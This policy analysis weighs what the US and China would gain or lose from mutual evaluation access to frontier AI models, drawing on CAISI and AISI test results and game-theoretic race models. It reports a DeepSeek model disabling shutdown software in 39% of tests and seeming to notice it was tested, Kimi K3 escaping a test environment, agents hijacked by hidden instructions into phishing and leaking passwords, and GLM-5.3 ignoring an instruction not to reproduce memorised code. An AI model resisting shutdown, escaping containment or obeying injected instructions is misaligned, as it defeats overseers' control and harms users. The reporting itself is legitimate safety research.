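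CAISI works for a government with a stake in how its evaluations turn out. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced it as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI says it committed to its tests for V4 Pro before it had the results, which limits the room for bias, but outsiders cannot check a private test like PortBench, and Chinese officials would have particular reason to doubt its results.

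### What the weights leave out

A leading state cannot learn everything it wants to know from a model's weights. Developers of open-weight models usually withhold their training data and code, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out. CAISI could therefore evaluate GLM-5.2 thoroughly and still not know how much computing power Z.ai had used to develop it, or whether the company had a stronger model in-house.

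Developers also know how to get the best from their own models. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had published for mathematics problems, and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that it had set the model up correctly, and warned that Z.ai's own service might behave differently, especially in tests of safeguards. American developers gave CAISI more help by letting it test Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the filters around the models switched off, which ordinary customers can't do.

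Chinese developers publish little about their own safety testing. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021 and found published safety results for only 31, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results available at or before launch. The companies may have tested other models privately, and a formal exchange would let the leader ask whether they did. For an open-weight model, the answer is probably the most useful thing that grey-box access could add.

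The test of Kimi K3 gives some idea of what evaluators lose when they don't have the weights. Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, the two institutes could run only some of their cyber tests, and they based their overall estimate on a single set of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code. The estimate is therefore less certain than those for other models, but even this limited access showed that China was behind and making progress. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target, while the best models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. But it completed the simulated company network in one of ten attempts, which GLM-5.2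 had been too weak to do in AISI's earlier test.

More access would also not settle every disagreement about the gap. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, but testers disagree about how strong it is. Anthropic said in September that the model produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, put it about four months behind. Irregular, a security research firm, found that GLM-5.3 could complete three of 13 attack scenarios, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. The testers had the same weights but used different tests, so a treaty that gave them better access would leave most of the disagreement in place.

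### Safeguards and cheaper methods

A leading state has a direct interest in the safeguards on a rival's models because hackers can use those models from anywhere. In October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). Kimi K3 broke out of one of AISI's test environments, though it did not try to attack other companies' websites.

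The leader can learn most of this from the published weights, but learning about the problem doesn't fix it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so it matters more what the model can do without them. Formal access could give the leader time to prepare for those capabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. According to Ding and Anderson, Z.ai also warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights. With access during those two weeks, American evaluators could have used the model to look for flaws in American software and had some of them repaired before hackers got the model.

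The value of learning cheaper methods from the trailing state's model is harder to estimate. In September 2025, CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model at a similar level of performance. By May 2026, it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The two comparisons use advertised prices and different American models, so they are only a rough sign that Chinese developers have become more efficient. V4 Pro's weights show its design but not DeepSeek's training methods.

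Beijing seems to think those methods are worth protecting. In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export licences for the most advanced models, and ChinaTalk lists technology for training models and running them faster among the items covered. Chinese firms have had to economise on computing power, since none of their released models used more than about 2 × 10^25 operations in training, a fifth of the proposed threshold. American firms could use the same methods on many more chips, so the leading state might gain a lot from learning them. But an evaluator who only tests a model wouldn't learn these methods, and a Chinese developer would have little reason to explain them.

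### If China closes its best models

As long as China publishes its best models, Washington has little reason to pay for access to them. In July 2026, continued publication began to look less certain. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters report that Chinese officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on that access. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, wrote that China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed. The Reuters report was more tentative. Its sources, quoted in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, said that the scope was still under discussion and that the limits might apply only to future models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, noted that Xi had called for both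 openness and security and control in the same July speech, and concluded that Beijing hadn't yet decided how to balance them.

The October proposal was more definite. It would require a developer to get a licence before exporting the weights of a model that passed any one of three thresholds: 10^26 operations of training, 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on some public measure. ChinaTalk found that four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had passed the second threshold. The third is vague enough to cover many more. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the draft exempts technology that is already public, and that officials promised simpler procedures such as automatic licences for open-source exports. China could therefore adopt the rules and still let most open-weight releases go ahead. The law firm Herbert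 Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies*, still described the rules as a proposal on 3 December.

Some companies have already restricted their releases. Ding and Anderson reported that by November Alibaba had released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights. This may have had little to do with the draft, since Alibaba had first kept a top model closed in the spring, apparently for business reasons. Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest models before release. This makes the released models safer, but an American evaluator who downloads one measures only the weakened version, and the developer may still have the stronger one.

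What an exchange adds for the leader would depend on how far this goes:

| The trailer's best model | What the leader can do without a treaty | What formal access would add |
|---|---|---|
| Weights published | Test at any depth, on its own computers | Training records, the developer's safety tests, models still in development |
| Weights closed, service on sale | Black-box tests, with the developer able to read the questions | Tests with the filters off, reasoning traces, possibly the weights on the developer's premises |
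| Withheld from the public | No direct testing | Nearly everything, beginning with a first measurement |

The October draft would move some models from the first row to the second, because China's commerce ministry said access through certain online services would stay outside the controls, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. Black-box tests can still reveal a lot. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, tested a DeepSeek model through its public service. The model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests when it was warned of an imminent shutdown, and in 2% when it was told to allow the shutdown, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. But the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in normal use. An evaluator with white-box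 access might be able to check this from the model's internal activity.

Closing its models would therefore give China something to trade. But publishing weights has won Chinese firms users around the world, and Beijing would be unlikely to give that up just to improve its position in a negotiation over testing. If China closes its models anyway because of security concerns, the leading state would gain much more from mutual access than it does now.

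### What the trailer gives up

Some of what the leading state learns can harm the trailing state. A poor result could embarrass a developer that has advertised better ones, and might cost it money. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its market value had grown from $7 billion to about $65 billion by July, according to CAISI. Some results are also sensitive for the Chinese government. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate Communist Party narratives as American models did. It later found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English.

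Training records would reveal more. If evaluators found large amounts of text written by Claude or GPT models in the training data, the American accusations of distillation would be much harder to deny. The records might also show which chips a developer had used, and where. DeepSeek is trying to replace American chips with Huawei's, according to Tom's Hardware, and Washington would like to know how well that is going. It would also like to know which foreign data centres still rent advanced chips to Chinese firms, so that it could stop the rentals. The trailing state would therefore have good reason to refuse access to these records, even if it were willing to let evaluators query its models.

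Exploitable flaws are the most dangerous thing for a trailing state to reveal. CAISI tested AI agents, which carry out tasks such as reading email and running programs, by hiding malicious instructions in the material they worked on. Agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over passwords. CAISI found GLM-5.2 much harder to hijack. None of the publicly known attacks worked, though an automated search for new ones succeeded sooner than it did against closed American models. A state that let its rival run such a search on a model used in its own ministries would give the rival a way to hijack it. Rivals can already search open-weight models for flaws, so mutual access would create a new risk only for closed ones.

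### What the questions give away

Evaluators reveal something too, since whoever runs the model can usually read the questions. CAISI's private tests include sensitive questions, such as 30 requests for help with cyberattacks and a set about biology. Anyone who saw the biology questions would learn which biological information the US government considers dangerous. A question about a particular make of power-station controller would suggest that the evaluator's country relied on it or was planning to attack it.

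A private test also loses value once the other side has seen it. If CAISI ran PortBench on a Chinese company's servers, the company could save the problems and train its next model on them. Public tests avoid this, but they are often less reliable because a model may have memorised the answers. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after testers had told it not to, according to The Straits Times.

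Open weights let American evaluators test Chinese models without revealing the questions to the developers. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own servers, though secrecy may not have been the reason. Chinese evaluators cannot do this with the leading American models, which are closed.

Chinese authorities already worry about this kind of exposure. In July 2026 MacCarthy wrote that they had told users to uninstall and avoid Anthropic's models, citing security flaws that allowed American surveillance. He offers no evidence that such surveillance took place, but the suspicion had some basis. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* reports that Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, after a developer found code in it that checked whether a user was in China or linked to a Chinese AI laboratory.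 Anthropic said it had added the code to combat distillation and would remove it. If Beijing worries about what ordinary programmers reveal to an American model, it would worry more about a government team asking that model about the attacks China fears most. American evaluators would face the same problem if China's best models were available only on Chinese servers.

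## How knowledge of the gap changes each side's behaviour

An exchange would also show each government how far ahead or behind it is, which could change how it runs its AI programme. A trailing state that discovers it is almost level might drop safety work to overtake, while a leading state that discovers its rival is a year behind might spend longer on testing. Neither Washington nor Beijing has tried such an exchange, so the evidence comes from game theory, earlier arms races and one experiment with paid volunteers.

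### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI.

Chance gives each team a capability c, somewhere between 0 and a maximum µ. The team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is

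score = c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A successful winner gets 1, and a disaster leaves everyone with 0. If the rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 the rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The maximum capability, µ, sets how much capability matters compared with recklessness. Giving up all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so at µ = 2 the strongest possible team could take every precaution and still beat the weakest possible team that took none.

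How much safety a team chooses depends on what it knows. Suppose there are two teams and neither knows any capability, even its own, so each expects to win half the time. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when s × e/µ = 1/2, so each team chooses

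s = µ / 2e

up to the maximum of 1.

If each team knows only its own capability c, it chooses a safety level of s = c / (1 + e), again capped at 1. Weak teams cut safety the most because they seldom win, and so seldom suffer for the risks they take.

If both teams know both capabilities, the gap between them, Δ, decides the outcome. When the leader chooses safety s, the trailer can overtake only by going below s − Δ, which would give it a payoff of just under s − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e) × s. The leader can raise its safety only until these two payoffs are equal, which happens at

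s = Δ / e

With e = 1 and a gap of 0.6, the leader chooses 60% safety. With a gap of 0.1, it chooses 10%, and the race ends in disaster nine times out of ten.

The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams. It shows the risk of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| Enmity (e) | Weight of capability (µ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
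|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Risk is lowest when neither state knows its own capability or the other's, but a treaty can't create that ignorance because each state already knows roughly how good its own models are. Mutual access would let each state know the other's capability as well as its own. In the table, this change can raise the risk (for example, from 33% to 42%) or lower it (from 56% to 42%). The paper's formulas don't fully support its abstract's claim that danger increases the more teams know about each other.

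Whether knowing the gap makes a race safer depends on when teams become reckless. If capabilities are secret, only weak teams take large risks, so the winner is reckless only when both teams are weak, whereas if capabilities are known, the winner is reckless whenever the two are close. As capability comes to matter more, the chance that both teams are weak enough to be reckless falls faster than the chance that they are close enough to be, so secrecy becomes safer. Openness is safer when enmity is low and capability matters little.

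Several assumptions make the model a poor fit for the United States and China. In the model, teams choose their level of safety once and cannot react to each other afterwards. It treats their capabilities as unrelated, but Chinese developers learn from American AI models, which probably keeps the two countries closer than chance would. It also assumes that a team that doesn't know its rival's capability has no information about it, but Washington and Beijing already have rough estimates, which access would only sharpen.

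In the model, the gap that matters is between the best team and the next best, which is probably another American company. A leading American developer may cut safety because of the American developer just behind it, whatever its government learns about China. At e = 1 and µ = 2, with all capabilities known, extra teams raise the risk from 42% with two teams to 67% with five.

### When the better team can still lose

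Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extended the model by letting luck play a part. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × (k₁ − k₂)))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A state that is ahead by 0.2 wins 55% of the time when m is 1, and 88% of the time when m is 10. Cutting safety to gain a small lead is therefore much more tempting in a decisive race.

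Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. In their main simulation, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, private knowledge becomes safer when decisiveness (m) exceeds 6. Even then, it may be only slightly safer. If the higher score always wins, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give a risk of about 49% at the same µ and enmity, whether capabilities are private or public.

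It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in early research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when a new technology improves on an existing one. In 2023 they warned that media excitement about language models might make governments race without good reason. By late 2026 developers in both countries were improving the same broad kind of model, and many thought they knew how to make it better. That looks closer to the decisive race, in which openness is more dangerous, but this is a guess.

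A trailing developer also has to be close enough to overtake the leader by dropping precautions. Suppose a Chinese developer could release its next model three months sooner if it dropped every precaution. If it were six months behind, it still could not overtake its American rival, so the rival could keep all its own precautions. If dropping precautions saved a year, the same six-month gap would equal 0.5 in the formal model, and at e = 1 the leader would choose only 50% safety. The time a developer would actually save is hard to estimate. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 was short compared with the gap, but safety work earlier in development takes time too.

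A trailing state's behaviour also depends on how hostile the rivals are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a trailing state leaves a risky technology alone until it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the trailing state is not very capable. A very hostile trailing state that is close behind may cut corners on safety.

### What earlier arms races suggest

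Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with historical races. In the 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and in 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that its factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented the race if it had credibly shared the truth. But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after learning it was ahead.

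The Manhattan Project is a similar case. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Yet the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was apparent that Germany would lose the war. In both cases, fear of a rival's progress helped start the programme, and the programme continued after news that the rival was behind. A state that learns it has a comfortable lead may therefore not slow down, even though it could.

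The space race shows how a trailing state may react. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and surprised American officials who had given their own satellite low priority. The United States launched its own four months later and spent more than 4% of its federal budget on NASA from 1964 to 1966. Emery-Xu and colleagues present this as a race between close rivals that could see each other's progress.

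Sputnik also shows a weakness in both models, which fix each side's capability in advance. In the models, the trailing side can take more risks or accept defeat, but a real one can also spend more. ChatGPT drew DeepSeek into language models even though an American company was far ahead. A large lead could therefore draw the trailing side into a field as well as discourage it.

Other cases support the calming effect. Most states that could build nuclear weapons, such as Argentina and Brazil, have not done so, and Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this partly to a gap that everyone can see. Those states also received civilian nuclear technology and faced retaliation if they broke the rules, so knowledge of the gap was not the only reason. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without provoking its rivals to build their own. Because these cases were chosen to fit the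 model, they illustrate it but do not test it.

### The laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a small version of an AI race. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, in 172 pairs.

Each participant ran an imaginary company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5 steps, and unsafe choices also paid more right away. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won a £2 prize. A winner who had made unsafe choices could lose everything, with a probability that depended on how many they had made. If every choice was unsafe, the probability was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

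The predictions made in advance were wrong. Players made unsafe choices about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

The claim in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers added later. When both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter (a coefficient of −0.296, p = 0.048). Without a control for the player's first choice, the estimate was −0.238 and not statistically significant (p = 0.113).

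The effect of race position also seems to depend on the situation. When both players had just made unsafe choices, the paper's coefficients add up to about +0.2, so being ahead went with slightly more unsafe play. Simpler analyses that estimate one average effect of position also gave small positive figures, which were not significant at the 5% level. This may be partly because unsafe choices put players ahead in the first place. Falling behind may lead to unsafe choices in some circumstances, but the paper's title overstates the results.

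A rival's last move had a clearer effect. When a player was about level with its rival and had just chosen safe development, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds that the player would then choose unsafe development by about 1.8 (p = 0.002).

The experiment is weak evidence about how states would react to mutual access. Players could always see exactly how far ahead or behind they were, so the experiment could not show what happens when a player who has been guessing learns the actual gap. Setbacks hurt only the winner, who lost a few pounds, whereas an AI disaster could hurt both countries. Unlike the players, governments also have advisers, months to decide and ways to talk to each other.

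If the effect of a rival's last move does carry over, what evaluators learn about the rival's conduct may matter more than its score. Evidence that the rival had skipped its safety tests could give a government's own developers an argument for skipping theirs, while evidence of careful testing might have the opposite effect.

### Catching a rival that speeds up

Neither the race models nor the experiment includes an agreement to slow down. Under such an agreement, each side needs to know whether the other is complying, and that information can reduce the danger.

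In September 2026, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for slower development, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) modelled a race between two firms. Each firm chooses a speed of development between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, below 1. There is no danger while neither firm's capability exceeds the level that safety research has reached. When either does, a disaster can happen at any moment and would end both firms' profits. A firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows.

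The firms can avoid all danger if both develop at speed g, which the paper calls pacing. Either of them could cheat by developing at full speed. If its new models stay hidden for a period L before release, its rival won't notice until L has passed, and by then the cheat has a lead of

lead = L × (1 − g)

Suppose safety research moves at half the maximum speed of development. A firm that can hide its models for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. If it can hide them for only one month, the lead is worth about two weeks. The prospect that rivals will race in response deters a firm from cheating less when it can build a large lead first.

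Whether pacing survives depends on the danger as well as the delay. If the danger is low, no agreement holds, because firms gain more by racing even when everyone sees everything. If it is very high, firms pace however long the delay. In between, pacing holds only while the delay is below some limit. For example, one of the paper's illustrations uses α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, where α and β measure how profits respond to each firm's capability and r measures how much firms discount the future. With these values, and assuming that the danger is constant once capability passes the safe level, the limit is 0.09 units of time at a danger of 0.6 and 0.61 at a danger of 0.9. The units are arbitrary, but increasing the danger by half makes the longest tolerable delay about seven times longer. Earlier sight of a rival's models therefore helps most when the danger is just high enough to make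 an agreement possible.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator follow their internal research. Mutual access could do the same for states, but only if it covered unreleased models. Testing models already on sale would not reveal a broken promise any sooner than the release itself would.

The paper suggests that its results might apply to competition between the United States and China, but its result on hidden models assumes that the firms start level. In the version where one firm is behind, the follower in the equilibrium with pacing develops at full speed until it catches up, while the leader slows down, pauses or first races further ahead. If safety research is too far behind, the leader never slows. Washington would be unlikely to accept an agreement that closed the gap, since Bessent has said that American laboratories must keep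 their lead.

A gap also makes early access to the other side's models more important to the trailer than to the leader. A trailer that is six months behind and secretly gains three months will still be behind when the leader finds out, but a leader that cheats by the same amount could extend its lead to nine months. Without early access to the leader's models, the trailer has little reason to believe that the leader has slowed down. The leader needs the trailer to believe this if it wants the trailer to slow down too.

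### When the trailer's insight also helps the leader

Reassuring the trailing state can benefit both sides because the leader is also exposed to the risks that a frightened trailer takes. If a Chinese developer rushed out a dangerous model because Beijing feared an American breakthrough, an accident could harm Americans as well. Access therefore helps the leader when it removes that fear, but it can also create the fear and leave the leader worse off.

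The leader is most likely to gain from an inspection when the trailer's fears are exaggerated. The trailer may suspect that the leader is hiding a far stronger model or has secretly broken a promise to slow down, and an inspection could show that neither is true. It would help more before the trailer had committed money and people to a crash programme. The United States, for example, discovered how few missiles the Soviets had only after it had begun its own missile programme.

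Accurate news of a wide gap might also give the trailer less reason to cut corners, if it could not close the gap by dropping precautions and does not regard the leader's success as a disaster. But instead of accepting its position, the trailer may spend more to catch up, as the United States did after Sputnik.

The leader is likely to be worse off if the trailer learns that the gap is smaller than it thought, especially in a decisive race between hostile states. The leader would also be worse off if a test revealed a startling new capability and the trailer responded with a crash programme. Since the leader knows its own models, it could offer access only when it expected the results to reassure the trailer. The trailer might then treat a refusal as a sign that the leader was hiding something alarming.

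An agreement to slow down gives the leader its strongest reason to welcome inspection, because its restraint is worth more if the trailer can see it and respond. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) found something similar for agreements in which AI firms promise to donate part of any enormous future profits. Using the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, they showed in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that firms are often willing to accept a wider range of such agreements once they know everyone's capabilities. This knowledge can therefore make a bargain easier to reach, even though it can also make an unregulated race more dangerous.

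The United States and China have no agreement to slow down AI development. For now, the benefit to the United States of letting China test its models would depend mostly on whether Beijing's fears about them are worse than the truth, and Washington can't be sure of that. Washington would also have to weigh any calming effect against the abilities and techniques that the tests might reveal.

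## Weighing the two sides' gains and losses

Whether Washington and Beijing could agree on mutual access depends partly on whether each focuses on what political scientists call absolute or relative gains. A government focused on absolute gains would ask only whether the exchange left it better off than no exchange. A government focused on relative gains would also ask whether it gained more than its rival. If an exchange helped both countries but helped China more, the United States would gain in absolute terms but lose in relative terms.

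### When a rival's gain blocks a deal

The classic argument for the relative test comes from Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). Grieco is a realist, and realists explain world politics mainly by states' fear for their own security. No authority stands above states to protect them, so today's partner may become an enemy and use what it gained from a deal against them. He quoted another realist, Kenneth Waltz, who wrote that insecure states must ask "Who will gain more?", because a state that took two thirds of a joint gain might use it to damage or destroy the other. Grieco called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they fear others will pull ahead of them, but he did not claim that every state wants to dominate.

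On this view, a state will refuse or leave a deal if it expects its partner to gain more, even when its own gain is large. Grieco gives the example of Europe's attempt at monetary union, which broke down between 1972 and 1976 because Britain, France, Ireland and Italy thought West Germany was gaining too much at their expense. Similarly, Norway opposed Scandinavian trade cooperation until it worried less about its share of the gains relative to Sweden's. These were friendly countries, and the United States and China have more to fear from each other. Some of the scholars Grieco criticised accepted part of his case. Charles Lipson, for example, expected states to be sensitive to relative gains in security matters, which clearly include AI models that can break into computer networks.

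Grieco also wrote the idea as a formula:

value of a deal = own gain − c × (partner's gain − own gain)

where c measures how much the state minds a gap in its partner's favour. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, showed that the formula is more forgiving than Grieco's verbal rule. Suppose a deal gives one state 25 and its partner 60. The rule tells the state to refuse, because the partner gains 35 more. With c = 0.7, however, the deal is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state should accept.

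Lieshout also objected that Grieco ignored what happens without a deal. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it. A state will also refuse a deal that favours it over its partner if it prefers things as they are. Each side should therefore compare mutual access with continued testing at arm's length and continued suspicion. The leader may find the exchange more attractive on that basis than when it compares its own gain with its rival's.

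The theorists Grieco was answering, often called neoliberal institutionalists, argued that states can cooperate for mutual benefit if they deal with each other repeatedly. They usually illustrated this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does. A political scientist's essay, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), gives a standard version. If both players cooperate, each loses 1, and if both cheat, each loses 5. If only one cheats, the cheater loses nothing and the other loses 10. Over three rounds, two players who always cheat lose 15 each, while two who always cooperate lose 3 each. In an exchange of model access, cheating might mean showing the other side's evaluators an old model and hiding the best one.

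The threat of retaliation can keep both states from cheating if they expect to deal with each other again. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the example of spy satellites, which two rivals might leave alone because each can shoot down the other's. Model access could work the same way, with each side closing its models if the other did. But retaliation deters cheating only if the victim can still hurt the cheater. If one round of access let the trailer permanently overtake the leader, the leader would gain little by shutting out the trailer's evaluators afterwards.

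Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced states' concern with relative gains to the constraints they face rather than to their preferences. Economists similarly assume that firms always maximise profit, and explain differences in their behaviour by the market they are in. A state whose preferences stay the same may ignore a partner's larger gain when the partner cannot use it to do harm, and refuse the same deal when it can. Powell later discussed the balance between attack and defence as one cause of how much a state minds a partner's larger gain. If a slightly better AI model gave China a large advantage in attacking American networks, Washington would have good reason to care who gained more from an exchange, but it would have less reason if defenders benefited equally from the same models.

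Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern for relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states, but matters much less if they were not already in a prisoner's dilemma, and less still when there are more than two competitors. With several competitors, a state that refuses a slightly unequal deal with one rival may fall behind others that accept theirs. This effect is weak in AI because the United States and China are so far ahead of other countries that their contest is close to Snidal's two-state case.

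According to Fearon, relative gains can block a deal that would benefit both states only if the states cannot credibly promise not to use their gains to extract more from each other later, and cannot divide the gains in a way that preserves their relative power. Snidal had already pointed out that realists never explained why states could not divide gains this way. Grieco replied in 1993 that states sometimes do receive unequal gains, and that it was implausible that they would routinely bargain the problem away. His reply is fair as a description of history, but it does not show that two states that noticed the problem in advance could not deal with it, for example by having the side that gains more pay the other.

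The United States and China probably meet the first condition. No treaty could stop Beijing from using what its evaluators learned, or Washington from using its improved knowledge of Chinese weaknesses. Whether they meet the second depends on how large the gains are and whether either side has anything suitable to offer as compensation.

### A contest that one side may win

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) combines the security contest and the shared danger in one calculation. Two states each choose whether to race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all economically useful thinking, or to pause. The payoffs for a safe race are those of *Racing to the Precipice*, with the winner's advantage W in place of enmity, so the winner gets 1 and the loser 1 − W. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states suffer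 a cost C, which may be larger than the value of winning.

The leader might not win, because nobody knows exactly what building superintelligence would take. If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning follows the same curve as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, with uncertainty, σ, in place of decisiveness. A lead therefore helps less when σ is high. In the paper's model, pausing is completely safe, while racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe but adds 0.15 to the racer's position. The table gives results for two states in equal positions, calculated from the paper's formulas.

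| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Cost C at which a state pauses if its rival pauses | Cost C at which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, two states that judge the harm of a catastrophe (C) to be twice the benefit of winning (W) can both keep to a pause, but each will race if it expects the other to. Roussel and colleagues call this Trust. If the ratio of C to W is below 1.6, both race, and if it is above 8.9, both pause whatever the other does. When one state is far ahead, the leader may pause while the trailer races to catch up. With W = 1, σ = 0.1 and a gap that gives the leader a 95% chance of winning, the leader pauses even if C is zero, but the trailer keeps racing unless C is above 3.9.

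Under the formulas, access that narrows the gap can also make a mutual pause slightly easier to arrange. If access cuts the leader's chance of winning from 73% to 69%, the cost at which the leader would join a pause rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and the cost at which the trailer would join falls from 2.8 to 2.6. The fall matters more because the trailer is harder to persuade. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, a smaller gap makes the leader cut precautions. The results differ because Roussel and colleagues allow catastrophe to be worse than defeat, and give states a choice only between racing and stopping.

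Roussel and colleagues do not model uncertainty about the gap, but they conjecture that greater uncertainty would favour a pause, which would count against access. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The mathematics does not depend on that view, but the claim that governments are coming to fear catastrophe enough to pause depends on it somewhat, because much of the evidence consists of opinion polls and declarations from 2023 to 2025. Governments also spent heavily on the race in that period.

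### A worked illustration

A much simpler version of this contest can show how the two sides' gains from access might compare. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Let D be the leader's advantage, with the gap and the uncertainty combined in one number, so that the leader's chance of winning is p = 1/(1 + e^(−D)). Let S be the chance that no catastrophe happens, whoever wins. A safe winner gets 1, a safe loser gets 1 − W, and a catastrophe leaves both with nothing. The average payoffs are

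leader's payoff = S × (1 − W(1 − p))

trailer's payoff = S × (1 − Wp)

Suppose W = 0.6, so that a safe loser gets 0.4 of what the winner gets. The trailer learns something from access, which reduces D, and both programmes become somewhat more careful, which raises S.

| | Before access | After access | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's advantage (D) | 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Leader's chance of winning (p) | 73% | 69% | −4 points |
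| Chance of no catastrophe (S) | 90% | 92% | +2 points |
| Leader's payoff | 0.755 | 0.749 | −0.006 |
| Trailer's payoff | 0.505 | 0.539 | +0.034 |

The leader loses 0.022 from the narrower gap but gains 0.016 from the safer race, which leaves it with a small net loss. The trailer gains the same 0.022 from the narrower gap and another 0.012 from safety. Its safety gain is smaller than the leader's because it expects a smaller share of whatever a safe race produces.

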